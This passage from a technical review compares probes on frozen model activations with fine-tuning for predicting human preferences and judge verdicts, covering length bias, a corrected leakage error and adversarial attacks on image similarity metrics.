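In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface, for example because it is longer or more polished. The judges score below chance on these pairs, while the activation probe, which reads the same frozen networks, reaches 84.6%. On the easy part, the judges reach a median of 89%.

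Some of the improvement over a single verdict requires no probe. Showing each judge the two answers in both orders and averaging the results raises mean agreement from 57.7% to 62.5% without any labels, because it cancels a preference for the answer in one position. The per-layer probe improves on this baseline by 6.9 points and the activation probe by 9.6. About four-fifths of each gain comes from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On the other six benchmarks, their average gains are only 1.5 and 2.6 points.

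### How much of the gain is length

On LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer agrees with people 79.9% of the time. The probe can learn this pattern from its training labels, but the prompted judge is not given those labels. The length-only classifier is therefore a fairer comparison for the probe, because it learns from the same kind of labels. It beats the per-layer probe on both LLMBar and RewardBench 2, and it also beats the activation probe on RewardBench 2.

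Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this explanation by removing the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. On LLMBar, the activation probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so about half of its margin over chance survived. On a subset of LLMBar with balanced length, a probe agreed with people 68.4% of the time, while the verdicts agreed with them 48.2% of the time. These two results are their best evidence that frozen activations contain information about quality that is absent from the verdicts, although the probes may still have used cues other than the nine features. On RewardBench 2, a probe can add little to surface features, which alone predict 98% of the labels. After their removal, the probe beat shuffled labels by only 8.6 points.

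Probes also tend to help more on benchmarks where the length-only classifier is more accurate. Across the eight benchmarks, the classifier's accuracy has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the per-layer probe's gain over the one-order verdict, and the correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that surface cues mislead the verdict where they strongly predict the label, so the activations have more to add. But a probe could also gain more on these benchmarks just by learning length. The results with surface features removed suggest that both effects contribute, though the correlation alone can't separate them. As a practical rule, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading activations when the length-only classifier reaches about 75% accuracy, and rechecking that threshold in new settings.

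Length bias doesn't fully explain the judges' errors either. When Mukherjee and Sitaram projected a length direction out of the judges' activations, the length bias disappeared, but agreement with people didn't change. A trained probe did correct some of the errors.

### Where probes add nothing

On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, length doesn't predict the label, and the per-layer probe did slightly worse than the verdict averaged over both orders. The activation probe gained 0.3 points on JudgeBench and lost 2.7 on HH-RLHF. No method in the table exceeds 55% on JudgeBench.

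Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score one answer at a time against a rubric, which prevents position and relative length from affecting the result. They predicted that probes would have no advantage in this setting, and they found none on two benchmarks in Indian languages. This is weak support for their explanation, because the human scores had almost no correlation with either the judges' own scores (−0.006 and 0.013) or the probes' scores (0.017 and −0.053). Each benchmark had only 80 human scores to learn from, and when both methods fail, the result can't show that the judges' scores already reflected what the activations contained. Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that Lai and colleagues found the opposite on other rubric data, where combining the scores from several layers of a frozen model improved agreement with people.

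The probes also transferred poorly to new benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 did 29 points worse than the verdict. When the researchers trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth, the straightforward version beat the verdict in only one of eight cases, although a version pooled over datasets gained about 3 points. Transfer to a new judge on the same benchmark worked somewhat better. A probe trained on 49 judges improved the remaining judge's agreement by an average of 7.7 points on LLMBar, but lowered it by 0.7 points on JudgeBench and 3.1 on RewardBench 2. Anyone who wants to use such a probe therefore needs human labels for the kind of comparison it will score.

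### Probes and fine-tuning with the same labels

A developer could also use those labels to fine-tune the judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the per-layer probe with fine-tuning in two experiments. In one, they trained the probe and LoRA on 256 labels each, for four judges on three benchmarks. In the other, they used 3,349 labels each for the probe and full fine-tuning of Mistral-Small-24B, and tested both on the same 590 comparisons.

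| Comparison | Verdict before training | Probe, frozen judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 256 labels, mean | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |
| LoRA, LLMBar | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| LoRA, JudgeBench | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| LoRA, PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 3,349 labels, all pairs | 70.0% | 75.3% | 65.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, without safety pairs | 69.0% | 78.1% | 71.5% |

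The LoRA result is the stronger evidence about what fine-tuning can do. With only 256 labels, LoRA gained about twice as much as the probe, and it improved agreement on the safety pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF, where the probe reduced it. The full fine-tune did worse than the unchanged judge because its agreement on the safety pairs fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram used default settings, and they explicitly don't claim that probes beat a well-tuned fine-tune. The comparison does show a practical advantage of leaving the judge unchanged, since poor training settings can damage abilities it already had.

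Maiya and colleagues found the reverse for LoRA, with probes ahead at 5,000 labels. The two studies used different models, datasets, probes and LoRA settings, so they don't show at how many labels one method overtakes the other. They do show that probes don't always outperform LoRA when labels are scarce.

Two simpler methods agreed with people less often than the probe did. With 256 labels, across six judges and four benchmarks, the probe agreed with people 68.2% of the time. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%, and taking the majority of five sampled verdicts gave 58.1%. Again, nearly all of the probe's advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2.

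A probe's confidence can also help decide which cases to send to a person. On LLMBar, ranking comparisons by the probe's confidence gave an area under the accuracy curve of 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the margin of the judge's own verdict, so the judge was most confident in many of the cases it got wrong. Mukherjee and Sitaram also used probe labels to train small language models to prefer the better answer. On LLMBar, a model with 1.5 billion weights did so 78.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% after training on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, training on probe labels improved on training on the verdicts by less than 3 points.

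### HH-RLHF and a withdrawn 95.2%

HH-RLHF is useful for testing how well a probe predicts preferences when reply length doesn't help. Anthropic collected its pairs by asking people to choose between two final replies to the same conversation. Kirin studied it with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a frozen model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The probe uses the activations after the fourth pass, averaged over the final 384 tokens of the conversation. It picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of held-out pairs, and a small nonlinear network that scores each reply separately reaches 64.9%.

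Length doesn't explain these results. Choosing the longer reply gives 51.8%, and a regression on differences in length and in the size of the activation vectors gives 52.9%. Kirin's linear probe did better than the probes in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, which reached about 56% on this dataset. Kirin's probe was trained on 32,000 pairs, took 2,048 numbers as input and scored one reply at a time, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered. Frozen activations contain some information about people's choices here, but a small readout predicts those choices only weakly.

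The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a larger head with 4.7 million weights. This head compares two replies and returns a positive score if it favours the one shown first. The order of the replies was random during training, but the preferred reply always came first during testing, so a head that simply favoured the first reply would look accurate.

To separate the two effects, let s(c, r) be the score with the chosen reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first. The content part is ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)], and the order part is ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]. Suppose the content part is −0.5, so the head favours the rejected reply on content alone, and the order part is 1.26, its average in the reported model. Then s(c, r) = −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which is positive, so the original test would have counted the pair as correct. With the order reversed, s(r, c) = 0.5 + 1.26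 = 1.76, so the head again favours the first reply.

Kirin found that the head did this in 75.8% of the test pairs. Rerunning the original test gave 94.9%, and showing the rejected reply first gave 19.2%. Averaging the scores over both orders gave 64.7%. The same error had produced a misleading account of training:

| Epoch | Preferred reply always first | Both orders | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|
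| 1 | 83.0% | 63.7% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 65.0% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

Accuracy hardly changed after the first epoch, and only the preference for the first reply rose and fell. The first version had attributed the apparent peak and collapse in accuracy to the learning-rate schedule. Kirin had checked for an order effect by swapping the replies and confirming that scores moved in opposite directions. The correlation was −0.94, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check couldn't reveal a constant preference for the first reply.

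The linear probe's original accuracy of 84.5% came from a different error. Each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference vector d labelled 1 and its negative −d labelled 0. Kirin split the rows at random between training and testing, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. A linear probe without a constant gives −d the negative of the score it gives d, so it classifies a test row correctly whenever it classifies the mirrored training row correctly. Keeping both rows of a pair on the same side of the split removes the error. Other studies, including *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), also use mirrored rows, which do no harm when split this way.

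The same kind of leak made a probe that labelled single replies look much worse than it was. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply to the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe had been fitted to features of the conversation, so it tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was wrong, and its accuracy was 21.75%. When both replies to a conversation are kept on the same side of the split, it labels 54.9% of single replies correctly. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a reason to check for leakage, as is surprisingly high accuracy.

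Kirin's second version fixed the split but cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ. At the limit of 384 tokens, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical inputs, 615 of them because of the cut. The probe scored these pairs as ties, and the evaluation counted ties as errors. Accuracy with activations from all four passes was 56.5%, compared with 60.6% when Kirin kept the end of each conversation and gave ties half credit. Kirin has also withdrawn the first version's claim to beat trained reward models at 72% to 75%.

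### Heads for separate qualities

An overall preference combines several qualities, such as correctness and safety, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which of them are easy to read from a representation. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear classifier for each of six qualities, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers per quality. Most of their backbones were reward models, already fine-tuned on preferences and then frozen. They conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but do less well at capturing all six qualities at once.

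Their numbers support a narrower conclusion, because some labels are much more common than others. The table shows accuracies on the easier version of the test, which has two labels per quality. The last column gives the highest score of any reward model except UltraRM-13B, whose scores appear to be in the wrong columns.

| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, not a reward model | Best reward model |
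|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 75.3% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.2% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Another reward model, built on a different backbone, matches RM-Gemma-2B's six scores to within 0.2 points. Several stronger models also score exactly 90.9% on complexity and 82.2% on verbosity. Most likely, these classifiers always choose the more common label. If so, RM-Gemma-2B's scores are what a constant guess would achieve, and only harmlessness is clearly readable from the frozen representations. The best results for helpfulness and correctness are about 3 points above the constant guess, and those for the other three qualities are almost equal to it. Calculating accuracy for each label separately and averaging the two would test this,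 since a constant guess would then score 50%.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. Accuracy on the harder version of the test correlated with the language models' win rates at above 0.8 for every quality. The ten reward models differed in size and amount of training data, so the correlation may be partly because more data improves both measures.

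ArmoRM, a reward model with a fine-tuned Llama 3 backbone, has 19 linear heads with names such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity". In an informal audit, linear probes on the model's final activations predicted with 74% to 92% accuracy whether each head's score was above its median. This is weak evidence that the names are right, because each head is a weighted sum of those activations, so a linear probe should be able to recover its score whatever the head measures.

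On the first 800 pairs in the HH-RLHF file, the helpfulness head scored the reply people preferred higher 42.9% of the time, and the safety head did so 52.0% of the time. Only the readability head exceeded 65%. The pairs were not a random sample, and people had chosen some replies for being helpful and others for being harmless. On RewardBench, whose pairs test more specific abilities, 17 of the 19 heads exceeded 65%, and the safety head reached 85.1%.

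A sharper test used pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities. The answers in each pair differed strongly in one quality and little in the other four. The verbosity head picked the more verbose answer 95.0% of the time, so it does roughly measure verbosity, even though it agreed with only 39.0% of the overall choices in HH-RLHF. The helpfulness head was not the best of the 19 heads at detecting helpfulness. It picked the more helpful answer 67.0% of the time, while the safety and harmlessness heads each did so 71.0% of the time.

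## Controlled comparisons with fine-tuning: labels needed and transfer

Most of the agreement studies compared scorers that differed in several respects. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers train two methods on the same labels, ideally with the same backbone, and vary only which weights they train. Light heads do best in these experiments when labels are few or noisy, but the number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes them varies. On data unlike the training set, either method can do better.

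### Few labels and noisy labels

Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of the labels. They used language models to generate ten answers to each of many prompts from HH-RLHF, drew between 500 and 10,000 pairs of answers, and used a strong reward model to label the better answer in each pair. They then simulated careless raters by adding errors, mostly where the two answers were nearly equal, until about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels were wrong. They used these labels to train lightweight heads on frozen embeddings from the language model Gemma-2B, and to fine-tune two language models, Gemma-2B itself (with LoRA) and the older, smaller GPT-2.

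The light heads, which were multilayer networks or sets of decision trees, beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition. They matched or beat fine-tuned Gemma-2B when labels were scarce or noisy. With more and cleaner labels, they did about as well as Gemma-2B on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness. Their results also varied less between training runs.

Noise matters this much because it sharply reduces the information in each label. If errors are equally likely on all pairs, a label with a 5% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.71 bits, and one with a 45% chance carries 0.007 bits. Ten thousand of the noisy labels therefore hold about 72 bits, a fifth of what 500 of the clean ones hold. Fine-tuning has to fit many more weights than a small readout does, using the same information.

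The light heads also still need much less computing time. Once the embeddings are computed, the decision trees train and test in 8 seconds on a CPU.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared a linear probe with LoRA on the same 500 labelled pairs, using the small language model Qwen 3 0.6B. The table shows how often each method picked the preferred answer in new pairs.

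| Method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen backbone | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| LoRA | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |

Galatolo and Beloucif emphasize that the probe does better on two of the three datasets, but LoRA has the higher average (66.4% against 65.0%) because of its large lead on Nectar. As with the language-model judges, the number of labels alone doesn't determine which method is better.

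### A dozen examples

Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, use even fewer labels and train no scoring head. Their method runs the frozen model on labelled examples and records the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. It then searches for a subset of attention heads where inserting these averages improves the model's verdicts. To score a new answer, it inserts the averages at those heads, asks the model whether the answer meets the criterion, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

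The preprint of 2025 gives results on RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images.

| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", nothing inserted | 0 | 50.1% |
| Prompted judge | 0 | 72.0% |
| Prompted judge, examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| Inserted activations | 12 | 76.1% |
| Inserted activations | 40 | 76.0% |
| Inserted activations | 130 | 77.2% |
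| LoRA | 130 | 73.6% |

Twelve examples give almost all of the gain, and the next 118 add about one point. This suggests that the examples mainly make the model apply knowledge it already had, since a dozen comparisons could hardly teach it what people prefer. The lead over LoRA is less informative because it was measured against a single LoRA setting (rank 16, three epochs).

The same method seems to correct a length bias. For one test, a chatbot rewrote wrong answers to make them longer, and the prompted judge preferred the correct answer only 1.4% of the time. With 80 examples, the inserted activations raised this to 78.4%. But the examples had the same bias as the test, so a preference for shorter answers could explain much of the improvement.

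### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

A probe can also produce labels for training a language model. Galatolo and Beloucif fitted a probe to 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more from the same dataset, and trained language models on the result. Their main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Only the labelling step uses a frozen backbone, since DPO then fine-tunes the model with LoRA.

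For comparison, they trained the same models directly on 500 to 5,000 original HH-RLHF labels. Another language model then judged 500 pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the answer from the model trained on probe labels, minus the percentage in which it preferred the answer from the model trained on original labels.

| Model | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
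|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 judged pairs, a difference of less than about 7 points could easily be chance. Spreading the labels did clearly better than using the same number of original labels for two of the five models, showed no clear difference from using 1,000 original labels, and did clearly worse than using 2,500. The probe thus made 500 labels roughly as useful as 1,000, although it picks the preferred reply in HH-RLHF only 57% to 62% of the time.

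Across the three datasets, DPO models trained on probe labels beat those trained on random labels in 13 of 15 cases, but lost to those trained on all 50,000 original labels in all 15. The paper's results most favourable to the probe come from IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. On HH-RLHF, IPO models trained on probe labels beat those trained on all the original labels in three of five cases. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, however, they lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten cases. Something other than label quality must have determined many of the IPO results, so they are poor evidence for the probe.

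### A head for each person

Labels are scarcest when a scorer has to learn one person's taste. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, address this by splitting the reward model into features that everyone shares and weights that belong to one person h:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. They first fine-tune a two-billion-weight Gemma model on comparisons that record which rater made each choice, and learn φ together with a weight vector for every rater. When a new person arrives, they freeze φ and fit only that person's weights, for example 32 numbers. This last step is the convex problem from the theory of linear scores, so a few comparisons can be enough.

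Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. They defined 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible tastes. With ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices, and 30 comparisons each were enough to adapt it well.

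Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model on the same ten comparisons gave no improvement over leaving it unchanged. That model had been trained on the pooled labels of all raters. If half of them like long answers and half dislike them, the pooled labels don't depend on length, so training does nothing to make length easy to read from the features. Multilayer heads did poorly, probably because ten comparisons can't determine so many weights.

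A linear model is well suited to simulated people whose preferences are a sum of a few properties. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used public reward models as stand-ins for people, dropped the items on which nearly all the models agreed, and adapted to each model with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But reward models average over many raters, so this still isn't a test on individuals.

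The researchers also derive how best to spend a labelling budget. Suppose m raters each label n pairs, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given scorer, the difference between its average loss on these labels and on the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], with g = log(2/δ).

V_within is the average variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, and V_between is the variance of people's average losses. More labels per rater reduce only V_within's contribution to the bound. For example, if both variances and δ are 0.05, 1,000 labels give a bound of 0.03 with 1,000 raters and one label each, but 0.35 with ten raters and 100 labels each. The bound concerns how well the training loss represents new people, but learning a rater's own weights still takes several labels from that rater.

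Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find shared directions without any further training. They take 550,000 labelled pairs, subtract the frozen representation of each rejected answer from that of the preferred one, and compute the 100 directions along which these differences vary most. For a new person or criterion, direction i gets the weight

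k_i = e^(−L_i) / Σ_j e^(−L_j),

where L_i is the Bradley-Terry loss of that direction on a handful of examples. Directions that order the examples well therefore count for more.

The test covered five criteria, including humour and scientific rigour, with five examples for each. Two of the three backbones were reward models that developers had already fine-tuned on preferences.

| Frozen backbone | One trained head, no examples | 100 random directions | 100 principal directions |
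|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

The trained head had no access to the five examples, so the random directions are the fairer comparison. The principal directions score between 5 and 17 points higher than the random ones. For the reward models, the table gives the better of two random versions. On the Gemma-2B reward model, weighting random directions gives most of the improvement over the single head.

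Luo and colleagues justify their choice of directions by arguing that the best Bradley-Terry direction is approximately a principal one, but the argument has a sign error. For small scores, log σ(w·z) is about −log 2 + w·z/2 − (w·z)²/8, where z is a difference vector. They centre the differences, so the middle term averages to zero. Among vectors w of length one, the average of the remaining terms is largest where w·z varies least, whereas a principal direction is one where it varies most. The experimental results don't depend on this argument, because the labelled examples determine which directions matter.

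### What a head can learn from frozen CLIP

A head can only recombine the features that the frozen backbone provides. To measure how much this limits performance, *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie et al., 2026) compares a linear head, a small multilayer head and LoRA, all trained on the same similarity judgments of dog photographs. The judgments came from Qwen3.5, a large vision-language model, so the experiment measures agreement with a model, not with people. Qwen scored each pair of photographs in five respects, one at a time. The table shows fidelity, the Spearman correlation between the adapted CLIP's similarities and Qwen's scores on new pairs.

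| Respect | Linear head | Small multilayer head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Coat texture | 0.699 | 0.826 | 0.874 |
| Pose and viewpoint | 0.564 | 0.674 | 0.748 |
| Colour and lighting | 0.491 | 0.673 | 0.747 |
| Mean, including breed | 0.621 | 0.759 | 0.816 |

Unchanged CLIP averages 0.31, so the linear head achieves 61% of LoRA's improvement and the multilayer head 89%. Most of what the linear head missed was present in the frozen features, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The multilayer head had as many trained weights as LoRA had in the image encoder, so the number of trained weights there doesn't explain LoRA's remaining advantage. The training settings may partly explain it, since all three methods used the same learning rate.

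### Why fine-tuning can do worse on unfamiliar data

All of these fidelity scores come from new photographs of breeds that the training data included. Fine-tuning can lose its advantage on items further from the training data, as LPIPS did on the outputs of real image algorithms. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why. (This is a different Kumar from the one who compared ImageNet classifiers as similarity metrics.)

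The study compared full fine-tuning with linear probes on frozen features for image classification, using ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. On familiar images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and the probes 83%. On unfamiliar images, fine-tuning averaged 59% and the probes 66%.

For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, the backbone computes a single feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and a head multiplies it by v. The right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal backbone weights, b = (1, 1). The only training example is x = (1, 0), with the answer 2.

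- A probe keeps b and learns v = 2. It then predicts 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right everywhere.
- Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes v and b together. The gradient for b₂ is zero, because x₂ is zero in the training data. Training with very small steps ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ (1.60, 1). The training example is right, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but for x = (0, 1) the prediction is 1.25 and not 2.

Fine-tuning has stretched the feature in the direction that the training data cover and left it unchanged in the other, so no single head fits both directions. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove a general version for linear networks. Stopping training early doesn't prevent it.

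The remedy is to fit the head on the frozen backbone, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the small example, the probe's v = 2 already gives zero error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In the real networks, features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was one point higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and ten points higher on unfamiliar ones, and it was better than the probes' accuracy on both. Fitting the probe first adds little computation.

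The theory requires good pretrained features and a large shift between the training and test data. Ordinary fine-tuning beat the probes on the new data too when the backbone was older and weaker, or when the test set was very similar to the training data.

This condition helps to explain why LoRA transferred better than light heads in the CLIP study. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested retrieval on dog breeds absent from the training data. They measured it by mean average precision, which is 100 if images of the same breed always rank above all others. Unchanged CLIP scores only 22.1, so its similarities suit this task badly. The linear head added 13.9 points, the multilayer head 22.8 and LoRA 38.1. LoRA's lead also held on textures, flowers, cars and pets, where it added 14.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 and 8.2 for the heads. (The pet photographs include dogs, which partly explains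 LoRA's average.)

LoRA training on dog similarity can make CLIP worse at other tasks. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with written labels, and it averages 61.8% on twelve benchmarks of this kind. Ordinary LoRA training lowered that average to 56.7%, a drop that measuring fidelity on dogs alone would not have revealed. Ghiasvand and colleagues prevented the drop by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model's matches between images and texts. With the penalty, the average was 62.3% and fidelity was almost unchanged.

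Fine-tuning on one group's preferences might similarly make another group's harder to read. Galatolo and Beloucif studied this with PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds. In the pretrained version of Llama 3.2 1B, the average activations for preferred and rejected answers were clearly separated. In the version fine-tuned to follow instructions and match preferences, they nearly coincided. They conclude that alignment training erases such preferences from the representation. But their evidence is the distance between averages in a plot, and a probe might still find the difference along another direction.

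### Rewording and new subjects

Two reward models can also generalize differently because they read the score from different places in the same network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two types. An explicit reward model puts a linear head on the representation h of the prompt and answer, so r = u·h. An implicit reward model uses the probability π that the language model gives to the answer, relative to the probability π_ref from before training:

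r = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

This is the score that DPO trains. The theory assumes a frozen backbone for both types, with training limited to the head u or to the output layer that predicts words, but in the experiments the researchers trained all the weights of both. The study is therefore evidence about where to read a score, but doesn't compare frozen with fine-tuned models.

The implicit model's output layer has a separate row of weights for each word. When the rest of the network is frozen and answers are one word long, the difference between the log probabilities of two answers depends only on their two rows. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" therefore changes only the rows for "yes" and "no". If its scores for "sure" and "never" start out tied, they stay tied, and its accuracy on that pair stays at 50% however many of these labels are used. An explicit model uses one vector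 u for all answers, so the same training step changes the score of a new answer in proportion to h_new·(h_yes − h_no). The score for "sure" then rises relative to that for "never" if the representation of "sure" is closer to that of "yes".

In a simple experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four phrases of agreement to four phrases of disagreement. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Razin and colleagues then trained six language models of each type on ordinary preference data.

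| Training data | Test data | Explicit, linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs, same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

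Linear heads do better when the wording changes, but models trained on chat do ten points worse with a linear head when the subject changes to mathematics and code. The title's claim that implicit reward models are poor therefore holds for rewording but not for transfer in general. The cause of the reversal is unknown.

Razin and colleagues also rule out a popular explanation for the weakness of implicit models, that they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both types of model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models told valid from invalid routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't write a single valid one.

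### When each approach wins

A light head on a frozen backbone is a better choice than fine-tuning when labels are few or noisy and the representation already separates the items as people do. It is also the least resource-intensive way to give each of many people a separate scorer, using 10 to 50 comparisons per person, provided that the shared features include what those people disagree about. If accuracy stops rising with more labels, a multilayer head or features from a different backbone layer are worth trying before fine-tuning.

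Fine-tuning works better than a small readout when the frozen representation suits the judgment poorly and there are enough clean labels to change it. It is safest when new items will resemble the training data. When they won't, fitting the head first or penalizing changes from the original network limits the damage with little downside.

A random split of the labelled data is a poor way to choose between fine-tuning and a small readout of the frozen network, because it tests only familiar items. In Kumar and colleagues' averages, fine-tuning was two points better on familiar images but seven points worse on unfamiliar ones, and a random split would have shown only the first difference. Leaving whole subjects, image types or groups of raters out of the training data gives a better estimate of how a scorer will do on new ones.

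## Attack experiments: small changes that move the score

Attack experiments test a scorer on items designed to mislead it, whereas holding out whole subjects or image types only tests it on unfamiliar items. Almost all attack experiments on models of human judgment use images. They have turned correct results into wrong ones for every similarity metric tested, including formulas that contain no neural network.

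### Reversing a verdict about similarity

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used the 12,227 of 36,344 BAPPS test triplets on which all five raters agreed. They altered the distorted patch that a metric scored as closer to the reference until the metric scored the other patch as closer or the alteration reached a fixed limit. If people can't see the alteration, their judgment stays the same, so the metric's new ranking is wrong.

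The experiments used three main attacks. The single-step attack computes the score's gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same amount, at most about 6 of 255 brightness levels. The multi-step attack takes up to 30 smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and keeps the total change to each pixel value within about 4 levels. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's output. The table shows the share of initially correct verdicts that each attack reversed. Both versions of LPIPS use a frozen network with linear weights, while WaDIQaM-FR is a network trained throughout on quality ratings.

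| Metric | Correct before attack | Single-step | Multi-step | One-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 9,750 | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 10,191 | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 11,303 | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 10,976 | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 27% | 21% | 67% |

Pixel distance and SSIM, which have no learned features, lost between 18% and 70% of their correct verdicts, so this fragility isn't unique to neural networks. Under the multi-step attack, LPIPS was still much more vulnerable than either of them. If an attacker targets only the correct verdicts, LPIPS with AlexNet, the most accurate metric before the attack, ends up correct on 20% of all 12,227 triplets, compared with 38% for SSIM, 61% for pixel distance and 72% for DISTS.

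The share of verdicts an attack reverses depends on both the metric's sensitivity and the initial gap between its two distances. For LPIPS with AlexNet, that gap averaged 0.169 when the metric agreed with the raters and 0.024 when it disagreed. The multi-step attack reversed 99% of the verdicts that disagreed with the raters.

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye, without a panel of viewers, that the changes were invisible. This matters little for the multi-step attack, which typically changed the patches by about 1.3 brightness levels when it fooled LPIPS with AlexNet. It matters more for the one-pixel attack, since a single odd pixel in a 64 × 64 patch may be noticeable. On larger images of 256 × 256 pixels, the multi-step attack reversed 73% of correct verdicts for LPIPS with AlexNet, 37% for SSIM, 6% for pixel distance and 4% for DISTS.

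### Attacks borrowed from another metric

An attacker who has no access to a metric can compute the change on a different metric and hope that it works on both. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu attacked the AlexNet version of LPIPS by warping patches, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Warping reversed 4,658 of the metric's 11,303 correct verdicts. They then tested other metrics on the 2,726 warped patches that looked unchanged to them. For a stronger attack, they added 20 small brightness steps, also computed on LPIPS.

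| Metric | Correct before attack | Reversed by warping | Reversed by warping and brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
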